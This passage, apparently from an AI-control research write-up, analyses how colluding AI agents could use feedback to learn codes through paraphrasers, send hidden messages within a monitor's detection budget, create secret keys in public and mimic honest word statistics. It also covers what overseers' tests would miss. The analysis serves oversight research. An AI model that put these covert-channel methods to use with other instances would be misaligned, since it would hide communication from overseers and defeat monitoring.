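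So a signal that is nearly useless for correcting errors can be enough for learning a code, because the pair needs to learn the code only once, while correcting each new error takes new information. The agents also do not need to agree beforehand on what a task result means.

### Expectations that instances already share

Instances of the same model may have some basis for coordinating even without a shared code. If two people have to name the same number between 1 and 100 without communicating, they often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any matching choice would do. The economist Thomas Schelling called such answers focal points. They stand out to both people, and each can expect the other to notice them.

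In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have focal points too. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham with about 50 human participants. They asked the models either to pick an answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to try to match a partner. They asked each question 90 times and shuffled the answers to control for their order.

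They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If m_j of n players choose answer j, this is

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For instance, if seven out of ten players choose one answer and the other three choose three different ones, the index is 42/90, or about 47%. With four possible answers, random choice would give 25%.

The models agreed more than people did when the instruction was simply to pick an answer, but their lead narrowed when the instruction was to guess or to coordinate. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where the models chose middle options too often. More reasoning didn't help and sometimes reduced agreement. In some longer chains of reasoning, a model chose whichever option came first in a randomly ordered list, which is useless if its partner sees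 a different order.

This pattern suggests that the models agreed mainly because they had similar habits, not because they reasoned well about each other. That would favour copies of a single model. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed substantially more than mixed groups, because their answers varied less. However, their main analysis used open-weight models that are now fairly old. The models also had to agree on only one option at a time, while a code requires agreement on what every signal means.

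Even partial agreement would greatly reduce how much colluders have to learn. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the reviewer uses the numbering its partner expects, and otherwise it is equally likely to use any of the others. Right-or-wrong signals then have to supply only about 8.6 bits instead of 15.3. But an overseer with a copy of the same model would have much the same expectations, so a code based on these alone would not be very secret.

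### Codes learned through a paraphraser

In September 2026, Dineen and colleagues reported that pairs of models conveyed a withheld fact far more accurately than chance when both models learned whether each guess was right and the sender also saw the guess. They also reported that three pairs still did so, though less accurately, when a paraphraser rewrote every message from the start.

Fano's inequality converts these accuracies into bits. There were four equally likely facts, so if the receiver's guesses are wrong a fraction ε of the time, the information conveyed is at least

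2 − h(ε) − ε log₂ 3.

This is the formula Roger and Greenblatt used as an estimate, applied to a 2-bit message. Random guessing is right 25% of the time, which gives zero.

| Paraphrasing | Correct answers | Accuracy | Minimum bits per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 158 of 160 | 98.8% | 1.9 |
| Added after learning | 72 of 160 | 45% | 0.14 |
| From the start, first pair | 12 of 16 | 75% | 0.8 |
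| From the start, second pair | 14 of 16 | 87.5% | 1.3 |
| From the start, third pair | 14 of 16 | 87.5% | 1.3 |

The figures in the last three rows are rough because each is based on only 16 answers. Twelve correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy of about 48% to 93%, which corresponds to a minimum of between 0.2 and 1.5 bits. A receiver that guessed at random would get 12 or more right only about once in 26,000 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Three comparable pairs without the paraphraser each got all 16 right, so the paraphraser did have some effect.

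The three successes show that a pair can learn a code even with paraphrasing from the start, but they are weak evidence of how often pairs succeed. If only 40% of such pairs could learn a code, all three would still succeed about 6% of the time. All three pairs also used the same model, task and paraphraser, so the result may not carry over to other settings.

It is also unclear how much of the signal lay in the wording. The paraphraser often changed facts as well as words, and a consistent change of fact can carry information. In a later review, Dineen and colleagues judged only 10 of the 48 rewrites to be faithful versions of accurate originals. The receivers got nine of those ten right, so the signal in those messages evidently didn't depend on a change of fact, though the receivers might still have learned from such changes in earlier messages. This paraphraser was far from ideal, so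 the result doesn't conflict with the semantic ceiling.

Feedback can't have raised the capacity here. The paraphraser rewrote each message with no record of earlier ones, so it was a memoryless channel, and by Shannon's theorem feedback doesn't raise the capacity of such a channel. Pairs that learned with the paraphraser in place conveyed 0.8 to 1.3 bits per message, against 0.14 for pairs that met it only afterwards, but the channel's capacity was the same for both groups. Apart from sampling error, it was at least as high as the best rate any pair achieved, whether or not a particular pair knew how to use it.

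The pairs differed in their codes. Those that encountered the paraphraser late had learned signals that worked in unaltered text, and most of these signals did not survive rewriting. The other three pairs had learned from what got through the paraphraser, much as the sender in the four-input example learned which inputs worked. A pair that had agreed on a suitable code in advance could have done as well as these three without feedback.

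If an overseer tests a paraphraser on colluders that already have a code, the test measures how well that code survives, not the channel's capacity. In this experiment, an overseer that relied on the figure of 0.14 bit would have underestimated what pairs could learn to send by a factor of about six to nine. Colluders need messages to learn a code, and a brief exchange may end before they have a usable one. In a long exchange, the messages used for learning become a negligible share of the total, unless the overseer can make the colluders start again, for instance by limiting what they remember.

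## How feedback makes short messages more reliable

Colluders that know the paraphraser and share a code may still have too few messages to come close to capacity. Feedback can bring them much closer, even on memoryless channels, where it cannot raise capacity.

Suppose a sender wants to convey one bit, a yes or no, over the channel that flips 11% of bits. Without feedback, it must decide in advance how many times to send the bit, and it needs seven to make the receiver 99% sure. With feedback, it can keep sending the bit until the receiver has counted three more of one value than of the other. This takes 3.8 uses of the channel on average, with an error rate of 0.2%. About seven times in ten, the first three outputs agree, so the exchange ends after three uses.

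### What a fixed length costs

The same thing happens with longer messages. The receiver can score every possible message, raising the score when an output matches what the sender would have transmitted for that message and lowering it when it doesn't. On the 11% channel, the gains and losses are the same as in the earlier scheme with two groups of messages, so the true message gains 0.5 bit per use on average. After 200 uses, its average score is 100 bits, with a standard deviation of about 13 bits because some exchanges have more flips than others.

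A sender that fixes the length in advance has to allow for an unlucky exchange. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, showed that the number of bits a code can carry in n uses with error probability ε is approximately

nC − √(nV) Q⁻¹(ε).

Here V is the variance of the score gained in one use, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability ε. For the 11% channel V is about 0.89, and for an error rate of one in a thousand Q⁻¹(ε) is 3.09. With a small correction of ½ log₂ n, the formula gives about 63 bits for 200 uses, compared with 100 bits at capacity. The shortfall grows with the square root of n, so it shrinks slowly as a share of the total in longer exchanges.

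With feedback, the receiver can wait until it has enough evidence and then tell the sender to stop. Suppose the message has 90 bits and the receiver stops as soon as any candidate's score reaches 100 bits. If the pair chose its code at random, the probability that a particular wrong message ever reaches 100 is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. There are about 2⁹⁰ wrong messages, so the chance that any of them reaches 100 is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The true message's score rises by an average of half a bit per use, so it takes about 200 uses on average to reach 100. Exchanges run longer only when noise slows the score's rise, so the pair doesn't have to make every exchange long enough for the worst noise.

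This argument comes from Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú's *Feedback in the non-asymptotic regime* (2011). Their more exact calculation shows that, at this error rate, an average of fewer than 200 uses is enough to reach 90% of the channel's capacity. A fixed-length code needs at least 3,100 uses, even if the sender sees every output.

Average length can overstate a pair's performance, because the pair can lower it by giving up on some messages. If the colluders tolerate a 10% error rate, they can abandon a tenth of their messages before sending anything, and their average rate then appears to be 11% above capacity. Yavas (2026), in *A Tight Second-Order Converse Bound for Variable-Length Feedback Codes*, proves that any code close to the best rate for a fixed error probability must similarly make nearly all its errors in exchanges that take a negligible share of the time. At an error rate of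 one in a thousand, however, giving up adds only 0.1% to the rate, so it doesn't explain the difference between 200 and 3,100.

The gain depends on letting some exchanges run long. If a late message counts as a failure, the pair has no reason to stop before the deadline and might as well use a fixed length. Polyanskiy and colleagues calculate that feedback then adds at most three or four bits to the message on channels like this one. A loose deadline would hardly affect the colluders. In the 90-bit example, a limit of 400 uses would cut off fewer than one exchange in a million. An overseer that limits conversation length would therefore have to set the limit close to the average length the colluders need.

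### Burnashev's formula

The error exponent measures how quickly errors become rarer as an exchange gets longer. If the colluders keep their rate R fixed below capacity, the error probability of a good code falls roughly as 2⁻ⁿᴱ, where n is the number of uses and E is the exponent. More precisely,

E(R) = lim −(1/n) log₂ Pₑ,

where Pₑ is the smallest achievable error probability and n grows without bound. When the length can vary, n stands for the average length.

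In 1976 Marat Burnashev found the best exponent for variable-length transmission over a memoryless channel with complete feedback:

E(R) = C₁(1 − R/C).

C₁ measures how well the receiver can distinguish the two most different inputs. It is the largest relative entropy between the output distributions of any two inputs. For the 11% channel it is 0.78 × log₂(0.89/0.11) ≈ 2.35 bits, almost five times the capacity.

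Berlin, Nakiboğlu and colleagues, in *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability Function*, explain the formula by asking how long a message takes. To send k bits with error probability Pₑ, a pair needs an average of about

k/C + log₂(1/Pₑ)/C₁

uses. The first term is the time it takes to communicate the message, and the second is the time it takes to confirm it. A scheme by Yamamoto and Itoh separates the two. The sender transmits the message with an ordinary code, and the receiver makes a tentative decision. Because the sender sees the outputs, it can work out what the receiver decided, and it signals either "accept" or "reject". If the receiver reads the signal as "reject", they start again. A wrong decision survives only if the receiver mistakes "reject" for "accept".

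Confirmation takes few channel uses because the receiver has only two possibilities to tell apart, and the sender can use the two inputs that differ most. Communicating a 100-bit message over the 11% channel takes about 200 uses. Confirming it takes about four more for an error rate of one in a thousand, or a total of about eight more for one in a million. The formula leaves out smaller terms that matter at this length, but it shows that a thousandfold reduction in errors can take few extra uses. Berlin and colleagues' proof that no scheme can beat this exponent also has two stages, which suggests that every scheme that achieves it communicates and confirms in some form.

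### Stopping early and adapting the inputs

Complete feedback lets the sender both stop when the receiver is sure and adapt each input to what the receiver has seen so far. The 90-bit example needs only the ability to stop. The sender can fix its entire sequence of inputs in advance, and the receiver sends back a single signal when it has decided. Polyanskiy and colleagues call this stop-feedback.

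At moderate error rates, most of the gain from feedback comes from telling the sender when to stop. If one message in a thousand may be decoded wrongly, no code can send much more than 100 bits in an average of 200 uses of the 11% channel. Stop-feedback already achieves about 90, so adapting the inputs can add only about ten.

Adapting matters more if errors have to be extremely rare. Polyanskiy and colleagues note that stop-feedback can achieve an error exponent of C − R. Yavas (2026), in *Posterior Matching over Binary-Input Memoryless Symmetric Channels*, cites Forney's result that the best exponent with stop-feedback lies strictly between Burnashev's exponent and the exponent for fixed-length codes without feedback. Li and El Gamal (2013), in *An Efficient Feedback Coding Scheme with Low Error Probability*, note that the sphere-packing bound limits fixed-length codes on symmetric channels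 even if the sender sees every output. At the two rates below, codes without feedback already reach this bound.

The table uses these exponents to show how many extra uses of the 11% channel a pair needs for each tenfold reduction in errors. The message gets longer as the exchange does, to keep the rate the same.

| Rate | Fixed length | Variable length, stop signal only | Variable length, complete feedback |
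|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of capacity | 51 | at most 13 | 3 |
| 90% of capacity | about 1,600 | at most 66 | 14 |

These figures describe long exchanges. For shorter ones, Yavas's work on second-order bounds shows how much adapting can help at a fixed error rate. With complete feedback, the smallest possible shortfall from the ideal rate is about (C/C₁) log₂ N bits, where N is the average length. The best general result for stop-feedback has a shortfall of log₂ N bits. For an average of 200 uses of the 11% channel, these terms are 1.6 and 7.6 bits, though both results omit smaller terms that could matter at this length. Yavas notes that nobody has yet shown whether stop-feedback can do better.

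A paraphraser may not be symmetric like the 11% channel, and on some less regular channels feedback can help even when the code length is fixed. Yavas cites work by Wagner and others on channels where several sets of input frequencies achieve capacity but differ in how much the receiver's evidence varies. On these channels, a single bit of feedback can improve the rate of a fixed-length code because it lets the sender choose partway through between a set with less variation and one with more.

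### When the overseer paraphrases the replies

So far we have assumed that the feedback arrives intact. If the overseer paraphrases replies as well as messages, the sender gets noisy feedback on its earlier messages. Most of the theory on noisy feedback concerns Gaussian channels, which carry numbers instead of symbols.

Clean feedback greatly reduces the error rate on these channels. Suppose the average signal power equals the noise power, which gives a capacity of half a bit per use, and the sender wants to convey one bit. Without feedback, the error rate is 1.3% after five uses and 0.08% after ten. With feedback, the sender can use a scheme by Schalkwijk and Kailath, in which each later transmission is used to correct the receiver's remaining error. The exponent of the error rate then grows exponentially with the number of uses. By a formula that Gallager and Nakiboğlu derive for this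 scheme, the error rate is about seven in a million after five uses and 10⁻¹³⁵ after ten.

Noise in the feedback puts an end to this. Kim, Lapidoth and Weissman (2009), in *Error Exponents for the Gaussian Channel with Active Noisy Feedback*, proved that the error probability can then fall no faster than an ordinary exponential. Let s be the ratio of signal power to noise power in the replies. If the replies have a strict power limit, feedback can raise the exponent by at most

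2√(s(s + 1)),

measured in natural logarithms. For a single bit, a code exists that raises it by 2s.

Noisy replies can still be very useful on this channel. In the example above, the exponent without feedback is 0.5. If the signal in the replies has a hundredth of the power of the noise, the best possible increase is between 0.02 and 0.2, or 4% to 40%. If signal and noise have equal power, the exponent is five to almost seven times as large as without feedback.

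Agents exchanging text would probably gain less, because these schemes rely on the sender transmitting a very strong signal on the rare occasions when the receiver is about to make a mistake, and text has no obvious equivalent. Kim and colleagues point out that if the sender's power is strictly limited in every exchange, even clean feedback doesn't improve the exponent for a choice between two messages.

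With more than two possible messages, feedback can still help under a strict power limit. When the number of messages is large but the rate is close to zero, clean feedback doubles the exponent. *On Reliability Function of Gaussian Channel with Noisy Feedback* (Burnashev and Yamamoto, 2012) describes a method that gains 23.6% when the feedback is only slightly noisy. If the feedback noise has a large variance σ² relative to the forward channel's noise, the gain is about 1/(56σ²). It never disappears, but at σ² = 10 it is only about 0.2%. *On Using Feedback in a Gaussian Channel* (Burnashev and Yamamoto, 2014) raises the gain for slight noise to 33.3%.

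In these methods, the sender watches the first half of the exchange and then changes its code to separate the messages that the receiver seems most likely to confuse. With noisy feedback, the receiver can't be certain which code the sender has switched to. The sender changes its code only once, so the reported gains are not upper limits. Burnashev and Yamamoto state that with more changes the gain approaches 100% as the feedback noise tends to zero.

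A stop signal is easier to protect from noise than a full account of what the receiver saw, since it conveys only one decision. *An Achievability Bound for Variable-Length Stop-Feedback Coding over the Gaussian Channel*, a 2024 paper, mentions earlier work in which noisy stop-feedback gave promising results in exchanges of limited length. A faithful paraphraser would also preserve whether a partner wants to continue, since that is part of the reply's meaning. Paraphrasing the replies would therefore probably interfere more with adapting the inputs than with stopping early. At moderate error rates, stopping early helps most.

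Guo, Vithana and colleagues (2026) found in *Feedback Coding Enables Inference-Time Covert Agentic Communication* that feedback coding improved reliability in model-written text, in a setting where no one edited the text.

### What a one-way test would miss

A test on single answers, like Roger and Greenblatt's, can give a fair estimate of the long-run rate and still underestimate how soon a short message can get through with feedback. Suppose a 30-bit string arrives intact in 5% of answers, each attempt is independent, and the receiver can recognise an intact string. Without feedback, the sender must plan for 135 answers to be 99.9% sure of success. If the receiver can tell the sender to stop once the string arrives, the sender needs only 20 answers on average. Colluders could do better still with a code that lets the receiver combine failed attempts, which this scheme discards.

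An overseer that limits how many messages colluders can send could make a similar mistake. If it tested 200 uses of the 11% channel with the best fixed-length code, it would conclude that about 63 bits could get through with an error rate of one in a thousand. With a clean stop signal, a pair could send about 90 bits in the same average number of uses, over 40% more. To send the single yes or no, the pair would need about half as many uses as the test suggested.

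The overseer would be most wrong if it used fixed-length results to predict how many more messages the colluders need to make errors very rare. At 90% of capacity, it would expect each tenfold reduction in the error rate to take about 1,600 more uses of the channel, but a stop signal brings this down to 66 or fewer. To measure the risk directly, a test would have to let the pair continue until the receiver was confident, then record how many messages that took and how often the receiver was wrong.

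## How feedback affects the risk of detection

Colluders trying to avoid detection can't always use the inputs that carry the most information, because these may look different from honest messages. On a memoryless channel, a pair that shares a secret key can hide about as much without feedback as with it, for a given risk of detection. Feedback helps a pair without a key more, because they can use it to create one.

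### The detection budget

Let Qⁿ be the probabilities of everything the overseer sees over n uses of the channel when the pair colludes, and Q₀ⁿ the probabilities when both agents are honest. The detection budget δ is a limit on the relative entropy between them:

D(Qⁿ‖Q₀ⁿ) ≤ δ.

The formulas in this section are simpler with natural logarithms, which measure information in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

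The budget limits how well any statistical test can work. Let a be the fraction of honest exchanges that the overseer wrongly flags, and b the fraction of colluding exchanges that it misses. An overseer that flags exchanges at random, without reading them, has a + b = 1. Pinsker's inequality, which Bloch (2015), in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, uses in a slightly looser form, shows that the best possible test satisfies

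a + b ≥ 1 − √(δ/2).

If δ is 0.02, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. An overseer willing to flag 5% of honest exchanges then catches at most 15% of colluding ones, compared with 5% by flagging at random. A limit of 0.02 is tight, because the colluder in the first section, who used two equally common wordings 60% and 40% of the time, would reach it with a single choice.

The budget has to cover everything the overseer compares. If a pair uses 0.02 nats in each of 50 separate exchanges and the overseer pools them, the total is 1 nat, and the guaranteed minimum for a + b falls to 0.29.

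### The square-root law

Suppose an agent can choose between two wordings, called the innocent symbol and the unusual symbol. An honest agent always uses the innocent symbol, while a colluder occasionally uses the unusual one as a signal. The receiver and the overseer each see a noisy copy of the text, and one copy may be noisier than the other. P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of what the receiver sees when the agent uses the innocent symbol and the unusual symbol, respectively. Q₀ and Q₁ are the corresponding distributions for the overseer.

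If the sender uses the unusual symbol a small fraction α of the time, the receiver gains about αD(P₁‖P₀) nats per use. The relative entropy at the overseer's end is only about ½α²χ²(Q₁,Q₀) per use, where

χ²(Q₁,Q₀) = Σ (Q₁(z) − Q₀(z))² / Q₀(z)

is a sum over everything the overseer might see. It depends on α² because relative entropy has its minimum, zero, at α = 0, so a slight departure from honest behaviour barely raises it. Over n uses the total is ½nα²χ²(Q₁,Q₀), and setting this equal to δ gives the largest safe α. If M is the number of different messages the pair can choose from, the amount it can hide is then

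ln M ≈ √(2nδ/χ²(Q₁,Q₀)) × D(P₁‖P₀).

D(P₁‖P₀) measures how clearly an unusual symbol stands out to the receiver, and χ²(Q₁,Q₀) measures how clearly it stands out to the overseer. Under the square-root law, the pair needs an exchange four times as long to hide twice as much information.

For example, suppose 10% of symbols are flipped in the receiver's copy and 20% in the overseer's, and δ is 0.02. Then D(P₁‖P₀) is 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats, and χ²(Q₁,Q₀) is 0.36/0.8 + 0.36/0.2 = 2.25. In 10,000 uses, this limit allows the sender about 13 unusual symbols, which convey 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. In a million uses, it allows about 133, which convey about 340 bits. Without the overseer, the receiver's channel could carry about 5,300 bits in 10,000 uses.

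The sender can safely use only a few unusual symbols because the overseer can count flipped symbols and notice an excess. In 10,000 honest uses, the overseer expects 2,000 flips, give or take 40. Thirteen unusual symbols raise the expected number by 8, well within normal variation. With a hundred times as many uses, a million, normal variation is only ten times as large, at 400, so the sender can use only ten times as many unusual symbols.

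Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, proved that no code without feedback can do better, and worked out the exact constant when the receiver and overseer see the same copy. If that copy flips a fraction p of the symbols, the pair can hide about

√(2p(1 − p)) × ln((1 − p)/p) × √(nδ)

nats. This is greatest when p is about 8%, which gives 19 bits in 10,000 uses with the same budget. If p is 0.1%, the pair can hide only about 6 bits, even though the channel's ordinary capacity is close to its maximum. With so little noise, honest text almost never contains the second wording, so even a few unusual symbols would give the sender away. An overseer that checks only paraphrased text may therefore be giving colluders cover, because the paraphraser's own changes supply noise to hide in.

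### The same limit with feedback

Feedback does not raise the limit, even though a sender could use it to place unusual symbols where they help most, for instance by repeating only the ones the receiver missed. The argument below adapts the proof by Wang and colleagues to a sender with feedback.

Let W be the hidden message, K the secret key, Xᵢ the i-th symbol sent and Yᵢ what the receiver sees. The original proof starts from the mutual information between all the inputs and all the outputs, which is misleading with feedback, so this one starts from the message. By Shannon's argument for memoryless channels,

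I(W;Yⁿ|K) ≤ Σ I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ) ≤ D(P₁‖P₀) Σ αᵢ,

where αᵢ is the overall probability that the i-th symbol is unusual, averaged over all messages, keys and feedback.

The second half of the proof concerns the overseer. Honest outputs are independent of one another, so the relative entropy of the whole exchange is at least the sum of the relative entropies of the single symbols:

δ ≥ D(Qⁿ‖Q₀ⁿ) ≥ Σ D(Qᵢ‖Q₀) ≈ ½χ²(Q₁,Q₀) Σ αᵢ²,

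where Qᵢ gives the probabilities of the i-th symbol the overseer sees. This holds however the sender chose its inputs. Any pattern that feedback creates between one symbol and another can only add to the relative entropy on the left.

For a given total of αᵢ², the sum of the αᵢ is largest when all the αᵢ are equal. Substituting equal αᵢ gives the same formula as before. Feedback lets the sender decide which exchanges get more unusual symbols and when, but the limit depends only on the averages.

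*Covert Communication over Physically-Degraded Alarm Two-Way Channels* (Erdoğan, Kann and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general bound that supports this result. In its model, two users send to each other, and each may base its next symbol on everything it has received. The model describes one-way feedback if the second user sends only innocent symbols and the first sees a copy of what the second receives. In that case, the paper's argument gives the same limit.

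The derivation assumes that the exchange has a fixed length and that the channel is memoryless and known to the colluders. If they could end the exchange early, the sums would have a random number of terms, and the length itself might look suspicious. If they didn't know the channel, feedback could help them learn which unusual symbols get through, as it did with the unknown paraphrasers described earlier.

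Channel memory matters less here than it does for ordinary capacity, at least with Gaussian noise. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) shows that the constant in the square-root law is the same whether or not successive errors are correlated. The result also extends to senders with feedback when the receiver and overseer see the same output. Anyone who sees the outputs can convert them, one at a time, into outputs with independent errors without losing information. This turns a feedback code for the original channel into one for a memoryless channel with the same relative entropy, so the limit above applies.

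Feedback raises the ordinary capacity of these channels by helping a sender with limited power use that power more efficiently. But a covert sender's signals are so weak that a power limit has no effect, so feedback does not provide this benefit.

The limit also assumes that errors become negligible in long exchanges. At a fixed error rate the pair can hide more, as Laura Luzzi showed for Gaussian channels in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026). For example, the pair can accept a 10% error rate by sending nothing unusual in a tenth of exchanges. This dilutes the evidence, so for a small δ the pair can hide about 11% more in the others. Fano's inequality shows that a pair with feedback can't gain more than this at the same error rate, so again feedback offers no advantage in long exchanges.

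### Does the gap close in shorter exchanges?

In shorter exchanges, colluders without feedback fall well short of the limit. Of the 13 unusual symbols in the 10,000-use example, noise flips one or two on average. But if it flips five, the receiver is left with less than 10 bits of evidence instead of 34. This happens often enough that a pair wanting an error rate of one in a thousand can count on only about 10 bits. Over a million uses, the pair can count on about 260 of a possible 340 bits.

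Wagner, Shende and Altuğ (2019), in *A New Method for Employing Feedback to Improve Coding Performance*, proved that in exchanges of fixed length, feedback can reduce a shortfall of this kind only on the channels from the previous section, which let the sender choose between inputs with more and less variable results. Feedback lets the sender see when transmission is going badly and switch to the more variable inputs, which give it a better chance of catching up.

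They also proved that feedback gives no such improvement in the limit of very noisy channels, on which every input has almost the same effect. This theorem doesn't carry over directly to covert communication, although covert communication seems to fit the description because each use conveys almost nothing. In the two-wording example, each use conveys little because unusual symbols are rare, but each unusual symbol is easy to recognise because it changes the chance of seeing the second wording from 10% to 90%. Gaussian covert signals are a closer match, since each one is faint. Even for these, the theorem takes the limit of a long exchange first and the limit of extreme noise second, whereas a covert sender has to make its signals fainter as the exchange gets longer.

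The theorem also assumes that no input uses up more of a budget than another. Wagner and colleagues note that feedback can help when inputs use up a budget, because the sender can choose when to use it. Unusual symbols use up the detection budget. With feedback, a sender could stop using them once the receiver had the message, and use more of them in exchanges where noise had caused more errors. The average number of unusual symbols could stay the same, and for a small budget this average largely determines the relative entropy. Feedback may therefore recover some of the missing 24 bits in the 10,000-use example, but none of these theorems shows how many.

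### What replies cost

So far, the sender's feedback has used none of the detection budget δ, for instance because it came from a log that honest agents would read as well. If the receiver has to send hidden replies, they use part of that budget. The amount of hidden information grows with the square root of δ, so giving half the budget to replies reduces the forward message to √½ ≈ 71% of its former size, or from 34 bits to 24 in the example.

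Short replies use much less of the budget. Suppose the receiver only needs to tell the sender to stop, and can reply over a channel of the same kind and length. It could use the unusual symbol at five secret positions agreed in advance, and the sender would misread this signal less than 1% of the time. Using five unusual symbols instead of 13 takes up about 14% of the budget, so the forward message shrinks by about 7%. Reporting back everything that arrived would use far more of the budget, and in long exchanges it would not raise the limit.

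An ordinary reply may provide the same information without raising the risk of detection. A question like "is father dead or deceased?", from the telegram anecdote, raises that risk only if an honest partner would have been less likely to ask it.

### Two senders and an alarm

Interaction can raise the limit when both agents are sending hidden messages. Erdoğan and colleagues studied channels on which an alarm may go off if both users send an unusual symbol at the same time. A monitor that flags any step in which both agents depart from their usual phrasing would create a similar channel.

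The simplest way for the users to avoid the alarm is to take turns on a public schedule, but the overseer then knows whose unusual symbols to look for at any moment. They do better with a secret schedule, because the traces they leave can partly cancel out. In the paper's numerical example, the overseer sees one of four outcomes at each step, one of which normally occurs 30% of the time. The first user's unusual symbol raises this to 40%, and the second user's lowers it to 20%. If the two send unusual symbols equally often and the overseer can't tell whose turn it is, the outcome still occurs 30% of the time on average.

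For a budget of 0.02 and a million uses, the paper's formulas and probabilities give these amounts when the users share the exchange equally:

| Schedule | First user's message | Second user's message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public turns | 63 bits | 109 bits | 172 bits |
| Secret coordination | 81 bits | 132 bits | 213 bits |

The users don't need to start with a shared secret. They divide the exchange into blocks, and in every block each user keeps part of its message hidden from the overseer. At the end of a block, both users know both hidden parts and can use them to choose the secret schedule for the next block. In long exchanges, this takes a negligible number of bits compared with the messages. The method works when each user sees the other's unusual symbols more clearly than the overseer does.

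Most of the benefit comes from sharing a secret, and the exchange is one way to create it. Two users with a long enough key could agree on the same schedule in advance without the exchange. If their unusual symbols looked identical to the overseer, the symbols could not cancel each other out, and a secret schedule would be no better than taking turns.

### Making a secret key in public

Whether a single sender needs a key depends on whether the receiver or the overseer sees its signals more clearly. In the main example, D(P₁‖P₀) is 1.76 nats for the receiver and D(Q₁‖Q₀) is 0.83 nats for the overseer. The receiver has the clearer view, so Bloch's results imply that the pair doesn't need a key. If noise instead flips 10% of the symbols in the overseer's copy and 20% in the receiver's, the pair does need one. A million channel uses can then hide about 90 bits, but only with a key of about 100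 bits. Without the key, the overseer could compare the text with the pair's possible messages and notice that one of them fits too well to be chance.

An agent that has never conferred with its partner has no such key. Feedback can provide one, even if the overseer hears everything better than the partner does. Gündüz, Brown and Poor (2008), in *Secret Communication with Feedback*, describe a scheme by Ueli Maurer that does this with an open discussion:

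1. The partner sends random bits. The sender's copy has 20% errors and the overseer's copy has 10%.
2. The sender combines its secret with its own copy, flipping a bit wherever the secret has a 1, and publishes the result without errors.
3. The partner knows the original random bits, so it can remove them. This leaves the secret with the sender's 20% errors.
4. The overseer can remove only its own imperfect copy, which leaves both sets of errors. If these are independent, 26% of the bits are wrong.

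The overseer receives the random bits more accurately than the sender does, but its copy of the secret is less accurate than the partner's. A suitable code can use this difference to send about 0.1 secret bit per channel use.

Feedback can also add to secrecy that already exists. In another case from Gündüz and colleagues, the agents receive each other's bits perfectly, while the eavesdropper gets 11% of the bits from each agent wrong. Without feedback, the agents can send half a secret bit per channel use. With feedback, the partner can also send back key material at half a bit per use, which is enough to protect the rest of the message and make every bit secret.

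Maurer's scheme hides the secret but not the fact that the agents are sharing one. The scheme in Tahmasbi and Bloch's *Covert Secret Key Generation with an Active Warden* (2019) hides both. The sender transmits a few unusual symbols at random, within the detection budget, and the partner publishes messages that help the two agree on a key. If the noise at the partner's end is independent of the noise at the overseer's, the pair can create as many bits of key as the square-root law allows for a message. In the reversed example, that is about 90 bits in a million uses. The partner can then use the key to encrypt its own message so that it looks like another random string.

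The scheme depends on an unusual definition of innocent behaviour, under which the partner may publish as much as it likes, provided its messages look uniformly random and unrelated to what the overseer sees on the noisy channel. This might suit agents that routinely exchange random identifiers, but agents that normally write prose would also have to disguise their public messages as prose.

Tahmasbi and Bloch also allow the overseer to change the channel from one symbol to the next. The agents estimate how much the overseer has interfered and adjust the length of the key accordingly. The proof doesn't cover an overseer that reacts to what it sees, and it requires that the overseer's changes not affect what the partner receives when an innocent symbol is sent. The agents can also start with some shared secret randomness, which is subtracted from the final count of key bits.

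These schemes don't contradict the limit with feedback, because that limit holds whatever key the colluders have. Feedback gives them the key they were missing, much as it can give them a shared code or knowledge of the paraphraser. The effect can still be large, because without a key they might be unable to hide anything.

### When the square-root law fails

The square-root law suits a radio that is normally silent, but it may not suit a language model. An honest radio operator with nothing to send transmits nothing, so any signal departs from honest behaviour. An honest language model usually chooses its words at random from a range of possibilities, so a colluder that chooses words with exactly the same probabilities leaves no statistical trace.

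Suppose an honest agent uses two wordings equally often, choosing independently each time. A colluder with a secret key can encrypt its message into bits that look like coin tosses and use them to choose its wordings. Each choice then carries one hidden bit, and the relative entropy between the colluder's choices and an honest agent's is zero. Ten thousand choices carry 10,000 bits, even if the overseer reads them without noise. Wang and Moulin proved that a positive rate of this kind is possible with perfect undetectability.

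Wang and colleagues show that, in general, the law fails if a mixture of other symbols produces the same output probabilities as the innocent symbol. The pair can then use the most informative such mixture, and the amount it can hide grows in proportion to the length of the exchange. The argument about feedback also applies here. Under a fixed budget, the average output in a long exchange must match the honest one, and the highest rate among mixtures that achieve this is the same with or without feedback.

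A paraphraser can make it easier for a sender to match the statistics of honest messages. Suppose the paraphraser turns an honest message into "start" or "begin" equally often, a second wording into "start" 90% of the time, and a third into "start" only 10% of the time. If the sender uses the second and third wordings equally often, the rewritten messages have the same statistics as honest ones, but each conveys about 0.53 bit. An overseer that reads only the rewrites cannot detect this, but one that also reads the originals sees two wordings that honest agents don't use. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) shows that matching becomes possible on more channels as the number of inputs grows relative to the number of outputs. Paraphrasers usually have many more inputs than outputs.

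Reacting to feedback can make a sender detectable even if its choice of wording would otherwise match an honest agent's perfectly. Suppose the sender chooses between two equally common wordings, sees in the log that the paraphraser has erased its signal, and repeats the same wording until the signal survives. An honest agent would repeat its previous wording only half the time, so each repetition adds 1 bit, or 0.69 nat, of relative entropy. That is about 35 times the budget of 0.02 nat. The sender can avoid this by encrypting each attempt with a new bit of the key, which makes its choice of wording look random even when it resends the same message bit. Feedback is therefore safer for a pair with plenty of key than for one that simply repeats the wording.

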